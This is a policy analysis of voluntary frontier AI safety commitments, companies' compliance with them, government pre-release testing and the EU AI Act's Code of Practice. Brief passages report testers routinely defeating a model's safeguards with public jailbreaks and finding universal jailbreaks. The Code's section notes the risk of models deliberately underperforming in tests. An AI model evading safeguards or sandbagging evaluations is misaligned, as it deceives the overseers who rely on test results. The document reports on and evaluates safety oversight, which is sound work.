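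A participating organisation fills in a questionnaire at least once a year and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Under the *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD may remove an organisation from its public list if it turns out to have given inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report, but somebody else would normally have to find such cases because the staff do not look for them.

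The OECD received 25 reports in 2025. In May 2026 it launched a simpler second version, with more tick-box questions so that readers can compare answers, and invited smaller firms and organisations that only use AI. More than 50 pledged to report. The OECD (2026) list includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, but also the fashion retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic, which had pledged in 2025, were not on the list at the launch. The OECD had 31 reports under the new version by the end of September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*. The deadline for inclusion in its next review, originally 1 September, is now 15 January 2027.

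The wider membership may spread good habits among firms that have never written down how they manage AI risks. But the scheme is of limited use for testing before release, because the reports describe an organisation's practices over a year and are not timed to the launch of any model.

### Testing, outside testing and holding back

A company can promise to test a model, to let outsiders test it, or to withhold it from release if it fails. It can make any one of these promises without the other two, though press reports and government announcements have often failed to distinguish them.

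| | Will the company test? | Will outsiders test? | Will the company hold back a model that fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White House, 2023** | Yes, for major releases above the existing frontier | Yes, but the company picks them | No promise |
| **Bletchley statement, 2023** | It has a "responsibility" to | Governments will see to it; no company promises access | No promise |
| **Seoul, 2024** | Yes, before deployment | External red-teaming is "best practice"; no named tester | Yes, if mitigation cannot keep the risk below the company's own threshold |
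| **US agreements, 2024** | Joint research with the centre | Yes, the US testing centre | No promise in NIST's announcement |
| **G7 code, 2023** | It "should" | They "should" | It "should not" deploy systems with "substantial risks" |

A company that promises only to test its models controls both the test results and the decision to release. Outside testing makes the results more credible, especially if the testers are free to publish them, but the company can still release the model whatever they find. A promise to withhold a model if tests show it is too dangerous does limit the release decision, but a company that does its own testing can avoid that limit by testing badly or by interpreting doubtful results in its own favour.

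None of these texts contains the promise that would constrain a company most, which is to withhold a model when an independent tester finds it too dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest. By the end of August 2024, they had promised the US testing centre access and, separately, had promised to hold back models above their own thresholds. If the centre had found a serious danger in a new model, under the Seoul text the company would have been expected to consider that finding "as appropriate" and then make its own assessment. The finding alone would not have obliged the company to delay the release.

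## Have the companies kept those promises?

The companies have kept their promises unevenly. Most of the large developers test their models and publish something about the results. But eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published no safety framework by late 2025, and four leading developers have since weakened their pledges to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who read what companies publish, so it is more informative about what companies have documented than about how well they test.

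### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers, and looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest.

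OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it lists average 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers named in the commitments. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with a government, and they earned that point through their agreements with the US testing centre.

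A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the high scores also mean little. All 16 companies report what their models can do, but this information also helps them sell the models. The average score for watermarking AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies whose models don't make audio or images got those points automatically.

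The percentages also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same points. Wang and colleagues wanted future commitments to require a report after six months, partly so that outsiders could tell whether a company had changed its behavior because of its promise.

### The Seoul safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories each promised to publish a safety framework, and this promise is easy to check. Twelve of the twenty had done so when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the same twelve. The other eight were IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also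 counts eight and treats them as having broken their commitment. This is the clearest breach in the record, because no qualifier such as "as appropriate" excuses it.

Publishing a document did not always fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 signatories in February 2025 and found that most, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of it.

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, and marked down language such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

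The companies scored lowest on searching for dangers that nobody has yet listed, with none above 10%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which matters more for the Seoul commitments because they depend on each company setting a threshold for intolerable risk. Many of the thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so an outsider cannot easily tell when a model has crossed one.

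These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues took demanding criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. A company could meet the literal terms of its Seoul promise and still score badly. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The grades are also based only on what each framework says, so they will be too high for a developer that ignores a detailed framework and too low for a careful developer with a vague one. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. Its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025,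 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

xAI's change was unusually stark, but weaker wording is common when companies revise their frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the Seoul text a company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly, so Zhu also compared each revision with the company's own account of it. Companies failed to identify 64% of the significant changes clearly enough for a reader to learn what had changed and in which direction. On a more lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, the share falls to 30%. Weakened commitments were more likely to go unannounced than strengthened ones, by 70% to 52% on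 the strict standard.

An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding for this study, and Zhu then rechecked 244 of the 710 entries individually. No second person coded them independently. The gap between the strict and lenient figures also shows how much the results depend on what counts as an announcement. These limitations are less likely to explain the direction of the changes. Companies could easily disclose changes by publishing the new text with every change marked, as Anthropic has done for its main framework since version 2.2.

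### The pledges to stop

The most important Seoul promise was not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not bring its risks below the threshold. The latest evidence on it is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a company survey, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026.

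| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | B- | D+ |
| **OpenAI** | C | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C | C | D |
| **Meta** | D+ | C- | F |
| **Z.ai** (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- | D- | F |
| **xAI** | F | D | F |
| **DeepSeek** | F | F | F |
| **Mistral AI** | F | F | F |

Existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of AI that could threaten humanity, was the weakest area. The grades measure good practice, not whether a company kept its promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so their low grades don't show that they broke a promise. Mistral AI and Z.ai did sign, and two years later the reviewers were still urging both to publish a full safety framework.

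The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, accused companies of planning to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

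Russell's charge goes further than the finding. A company with a conditional pledge may still hold a model back, and it can argue that stopping alone achieves little if a less careful rival carries on. But the Seoul promise makes no exception for what competitors do, so a company that adds one has changed the promise for the situation in which governments wanted it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and claimed that it beat competing models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The company did not publish a model card at the time, although in 2019 it had been one of the first to propose them. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish the card later. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing card, Google did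 not make clear whether British or American government testers had evaluated the model. The UK institute had received earlier Gemini models.

The information then came out in stages:

- **16 April.** Google published a six-page card. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company put off the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and described a first report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager", as Fortune reported.
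- **28 April.** Google added a 17-page document on specific evaluations, according to TIME. It had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but named none of them.
- **Late June.** Google published a longer report.

People used the model for more than a month before anyone outside Google could read the company's findings about the model's hacking skills.

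Critics said that Google had broken several promises, including its White House commitment to report on each significant new model and its Seoul commitments to be open about safety frameworks and outside testing. In August 2025 a group of 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish evaluations on a set timetable, name every outside tester and give the dates of the tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

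Google denied breaking any promise, and in April it called the suggestion "inaccurate". In August it told Nolan that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK institute and other outside testers check its models, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK institute and with outside experts including Apollo Research and Dreadnode. But the institute did not get the model before its release.

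Google can say in its defence that neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publishing results. Calling the release "experimental" is a poor excuse, because the label doesn't change a model's dangers and the public could already use this one. Google may have literally met the weak Seoul promise on outside testing, because it did eventually disclose that outsiders had taken part.

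That spring, Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models outperformed it on many benchmarks. That argument fits the commitments, which cover only models that advance the frontier. Google could hardly have made the same argument about a model it had advertised as ahead of the competition.

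### The joint tests of late 2024

The UK institute and the US testing centre, then called UK AISI and US AISI, tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before both models were released in late 2024. They published detailed accounts of what they did and found in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

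| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| **Results published** | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| **Length of access** | "Limited period", length not given | "Limited period", length not given |
| **Areas tested** | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| **US cyber test, 40 public challenges** | Solved 32.5%; best comparison model 35% | Solved 45%; best comparison model 35% |
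| **US test of improving other AI models** | 57% of the best human improvement; best comparison model 48% | 48%; best comparison model 49% |
| **UK software engineering tasks** | Solved 66%; best comparison model 64% | Solved 50%; best comparison model 67% |

The testers asked the models questions and also ran them as agents, giving them software tools and a task to complete in a virtual environment. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies helped the American testers with o1. Both governments shared their findings with the developers before the models were released.

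Neither model was much more dangerous than earlier ones. Claude did worse than human experts on most of the biology questions, though with software tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. OpenAI's o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no comparison model had solved. The British results for o1 on "apprentice" level cyber tasks are less clear. The summary gives 36%, but the full technical report gives 46%, the same as the best comparison model.

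The most worrying result was that testers could get past Claude's safeguards. American testers did so in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and British testers found that they could do so routinely. Anthropic had the initial findings before the release and went ahead. On this evidence that was not reckless, since other models had the same weakness and this one showed limited dangerous ability. But the decision confirms that the tests gave the company information and did not constrain it.

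In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They also expected users with more time to find further ways around the safeguards. In the second technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that they had tested an early version of o1, which handled software tools badly and lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. Its low score on software engineering may partly reflect those faults.

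The public also learned the results late and incompletely. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned the government tests but left out their results, which appeared 13 days after the release. The UK institute withheld its biology findings for both models. Keeping details of biological risks private may well be sensible, but it prevents outsiders from fully checking even these tests.

### How often the UK institute tests before release

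The UK institute has tested many models, but its published totals don't show how many it tested before release. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), put the total at more than 30 models by December 2025. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* confirms that the institute tests both before and after deployment, but doesn't give a number for either.

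A large total doesn't prove that developers cooperated either, because some of the institute's work covers open-weight models, which anyone can download once they are released. In 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute says it compared the cyber skills of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models. It didn't need the developers' permission to test those two after their release.

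Evidence of whether companies gave testers access to models before release comes from scattered reports. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2024 that pre-release testing had begun. That April, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access before release. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without first giving British testers time with it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

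Access improved after that. In an early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute mentioned "several pre-deployment tests", and the joint tests of Claude and o1 followed in the autumn. In September 2025, Hersey found in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with the British and American testers, although no rule required it.

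A year later the institute reportedly lost early access to several important models. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Kelly still describes testing before release as the institute's usual practice.

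### What voluntary access has been worth

The case for voluntary access is that it has let governments examine unreleased models, which neither institute had the legal power to demand.

The British institute has learned a lot this way. Beaumont says its work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. By July 2026 its staff were also testing the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI internally. A regulator entitled to inspect finished products might never have seen those systems. This is the institute's own account, and the public can check little of it, because for its first two years it shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with companies, as UK AISI acknowledged.

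UK AISI did not publish its first general overview until December 2025. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises it.

Hersey sees companies' offers of access as part of an attempt to avoid strict British and American rules. If that is right, companies gain most from offering access while legislation is a real threat, and governments that rule out a law weaken their bargaining position.

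The argument against relying on such access is that companies stop granting it under pressure. Anthropic released Claude 3 without a British test, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the institute had access to it. In September 2026, two companies that had worked closely with the institute for years reportedly withheld their new models under pressure from a government. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which covered the weakened pause pledges, described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

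Outsiders cannot calculate how often access fails, because the institute's successful pre-release tests are mostly unpublished. The known failures may be exceptions, but they all involved new models from leading developers, which pre-release testing is meant to cover. Voluntary access has worked well for helping governments learn about AI, but it is much less dependable as a check on a particular release.

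## What does the EU AI Act require, and of whom?

Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend on what people use its AI for and, if it develops general-purpose models, on how capable those models are. The Act bans a few uses, attaches strict conditions to others and leaves most alone. The developer of a highly capable model must test it and reduce its risks whatever customers build with it, so some of what companies promised in Seoul is now a legal duty. But the Act's articles contain little about when the testing must happen or who should do it. Those details are in a code that companies don't have to sign.

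### Four classes of use

| Class | Example | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited practices** | Social scoring | Nobody may sell AI for this or use it this way | February 2025; AI-made intimate images and child abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| **High-risk systems** | CV sorting; AI in medical devices | Manage risks, document the system, keep a person in charge | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
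| **Systems with transparency duties** | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026; marking by older generators, 2 December 2026 |
| **Everything else** | Spam filters | Support staff in learning about AI | February 2025 |

The European Commission counts nine banned practices, and eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The banned practices include untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases, and using software to infer the emotions of workers or pupils. Some bans have exceptions. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for a missing person or for a suspect in certain serious crimes.

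The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets stricter rules for providers than for deployers. A provider breaks the ban by selling an app meant to make such material, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material. Someone who uses a "nudifier" app privately is not a deployer, so the Act applies to the app's maker, and only other laws can apply to the user. The law firm Cooley points out that systems already on the market are not exempt.

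An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot, or if it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and policing, and the Commission must review it every year, according to its FAQ (European Commission, 2025). A system with a listed purpose is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications. Its provider must still write down why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database.

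A CV-sorting tool does not qualify for that exception, because it profiles people. A software firm that builds such a tool on OpenAI's model and sells it to a bank must:

- look for risks and reduce them throughout the tool's life;
- use relevant and representative data for any training it does, and check the data for bias;
- write technical documentation and make the tool keep automatic logs;
- give the bank clear instructions, and design the tool so that a person can oversee and override it;
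- make the tool suitably accurate, robust and secure.

The firm must check the tool against these requirements itself before selling it, since biometric systems are the only listed uses that may need an outside assessor. The bank, as deployer, must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If the bank also bought a credit-scoring system, it would have to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it.

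The transparency duties are much lighter. A chatbot's provider must design it so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose that it is artificial. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.

Most AI systems fall outside all of these classes. Their providers and deployers have only a general duty to take measures to support the development of "AI literacy", or knowledge of AI, among their staff. Before the EU weakened this duty in 2026, they had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

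### The Digital Omnibus

That change was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed high-risk uses were due to begin. According to Cooley, the law postponed those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the eight older bans, or the transparency duties for new systems. Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months, until 2 December, to start marking the systems' output. Legislators also rejected the Commission's proposal to stop registering systems that use the narrow-task exception. They slightly reduced the number of high-risk systems by moving AI in machinery to separate legislation and clarifying that a component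 that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

The EU argues that the delay was needed because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A standard turns a general requirement, such as a suitable level of accuracy, into something a company can measure. A company that follows an official European standard is also presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. Without standards, each provider would have had to interpret the requirements itself and hope that an authority agreed. The EU argued in the recitals of the amending law that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than could be justified. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, also describes the standards as a major challenge that contributed to the extension.

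The first argument against the delay is that people assessed by these systems, such as rejected job applicants, must wait another 16 months for protections that the EU had already enacted. Data protection and equality law still apply in the meantime, but the Commission justified the Act by calling existing legislation "insufficient" for the problems AI brings. The delay also penalises firms that paid to be ready on time, because unprepared competitors can now sell without meeting the same requirements.

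The delay will in effect be permanent for some systems. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. A system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before that date. A firm that launches a CV sorter in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. The 2024 Act had the same exemption with a cut-off in August 2026, so the Omnibus extended it to another 16 months of new products. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. That date was already in the 2024 Act, although Cooley lists it as an extension.

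The lack of finished standards is a better reason to delay requirements such as accuracy and robustness, which are hard to test without an agreed measure, than to delay duties such as keeping logs, writing instructions or putting a trained person in charge. The EU could have started those duties on time and postponed the rest. The new dates are fixed, so the same problem could arise in December 2027 if the standards are late again.

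### What every general-purpose model provider must do

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they normally cover a model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. The guidelines behind it are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

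The provider of such a model has four main duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must record how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It keeps this file up to date and hands it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- **Information for downstream firms.** Companies that build the model into their own products must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The CV-sorting firm needs this from OpenAI, because it cannot otherwise meet its own duties.
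- **Copyright.** The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must use up-to-date technology to detect and respect notices in which rights holders refuse to let others mine their work for data.
- **Training-data summary.** The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 53 requires the provider to publish only one of these documents, the training-data summary. An author can use it to see what kinds of material went into a model, but the evaluation results in the technical file go only to authorities. None of the four duties requires a provider to test for dangerous capabilities or to hold a model back.

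A firm that adapts someone else's model does not usually take on these duties. In the Commission's view, it becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

### The threshold for systemic risk

The rules on testing apply only to models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below that level if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

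A developer can estimate the operations before training begins. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

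Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. The estimate is

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

which is 20% above the threshold. The model would cross it after about 8.3 trillion tokens, with a sixth of the training still to go. With half as many parameters and the same data, the total would be 6 × 10^24, and the presumption would not apply. With half as many parameters and twice the data it would be 1.2 × 10^25 again, so a fairly small model can cross the line if its developer trains it for long enough. The approximation covers the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative computation, so later rounds of training can push a model over the threshold too. To become a provider by modifying the 200-billion-parameter model, another firm would have to use more than 4 × 10^24 operations, far beyond ordinary customisation.

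The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. A company planning a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations knows early that the model will cross the threshold, so the Commission should hear of it well before the public does. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it refuses, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider can't delay them by making a weak argument.

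The threshold is a crude measure of what a model can do, because it counts only the operations used in training. Its advantage is that a company and a regulator can agree on whether a model meets it before anyone tests the model.

### The extra duties

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must:

- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it cause harm;
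- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, releasing it or using it;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 is much shorter than the Seoul commitments and in some ways less specific. It sets no deadline for the evaluation and doesn't mention outside testers. It also doesn't explicitly forbid releasing a model that fails, although a company that did so without reducing the risk would struggle to show that it had met its duty to mitigate it. One of the Act's recitals is clearer, referring to evaluation of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and to independent external testing "as appropriate". But recitals only help to interpret a law and create no duties of their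 own.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the third only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

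In the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments. Together they lead a company through the following steps:

1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will assess risks, what level it will accept and who inside the company is responsible. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also search for others, such as risks to privacy or democratic processes.
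3. **Test the model and estimate the harm.** Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability, using at least the skill and tools that a realistic attacker would have. They must also guard against a model that performs badly on purpose during a test. The company then estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares the results with tiers it has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail.
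5. **Reduce the risk or stop.** If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. It may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.
6. **Report to the AI Office.** A Model Report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. It contains all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
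7. **Keep watching.** The company monitors the model in use. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

A company must also protect a model's weights before release. Its security must at least guard against insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

The deadline for a company's first report of a serious incident depends on the harm. After learning that its model was involved, the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

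The fourth and fifth steps are much like the Seoul procedure, but the code closes some of its loopholes. Tiers for the four specified risks must be measurable and based on what the model can do, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that many companies' thresholds had no measurable condition. A company that revises its framework must record how and why, and give the AI Office the revised version. The rule against proceeding covers a model's development and use as well as its release, and has no exception for a company whose competitors proceed.

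The company still sets the tiers and decides whether its model is acceptable, as it did under the Seoul text. But it must now justify both decisions to a regulator who can see the evidence.

### Outside evaluators

The code's rules on outside testing go furthest beyond the earlier promises. In addition to running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. This testing is part of the full risk assessment that a company must finish before placing a model on the market, so the evaluators must test the model before its release. The White House commitments also included external testing but did not define independence. Under the code, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free to reach its own conclusions.

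Evaluators are entitled to the same kind of resources as the company's own testing teams, including enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues say 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. This is a guide, not a minimum, but it is more specific than the "limited period" that the British and American institutes had for their joint tests in 2024.

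A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases:

- **The model is no riskier than an earlier one.** The company may compare the new model with one that has already been through the full process, or that was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and there must be no other reason to think it more dangerous. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model could qualify. A company's new flagship should not.
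- **The company cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could apply often if few organisations have the skills and security to do this work, since a company judges for itself whether a candidate is qualified, but it would have to justify that judgment in its Model Report. The company also chooses its evaluator. The code names no testing body, though its definition of independence appears to allow a government institute such as the British one.

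The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by, for example, the AI Office and suitable third parties, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. The final text gives the AI Office no role in testing before release. The office receives the evaluators' reports, where these are available and confidentiality allows, and an account of how their findings affected the company's decision.

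So a bad result from an outside evaluator does not automatically stop a release. The company must take the finding into account, and ignoring it would be hard to defend to the AI Office later, but the company still decides whether to release. This is still stronger than the Seoul text of May 2024, which allowed companies to explain that no outsiders took part.

After releasing a model, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version and to a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. These rules matter because the published results of earlier government tests came late and left out some findings.

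### What the AI Office sees before release

The AI Office learns much less before a release than the evaluators do. It should already have the company's notification that the model meets the threshold. The company must also approve its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market and send it to the AI Office within five business days of approval, so the Office has it about a week before launch at the latest. But the framework describes how the company assesses its models in general and need not include results for the new one.

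Those results are in the Model Report, which is due only "by the time" the company places the model on the market, so the company can send it on launch day. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends a shorter report with its reasons for proceeding. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

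The code thus requires a company to finish its tests before release but gives the regulator no time to study them first. The company decides for itself whether to release the model, with no waiting period or approval needed, and then explains its reasoning. This avoids delays for developers in a fast-moving market, but if the company's assessment is wrong, the AI Office may not find out until people are already using the model.

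The public is guaranteed even less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. Google took weeks to publish its findings about Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking skills. Had the code applied then, the AI Office would have received those findings within about three weeks of launch. Calling the release "experimental" would probably not have postponed that deadline, because the Commission goes by when a model first becomes available in the EU. But the code sets no deadline for publication, so users might have waited just as long.

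### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European firms, such as Aleph Alpha of Germany and Pleias of France. The safety chapter will matter to these firms only if they build a model with systemic risk. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

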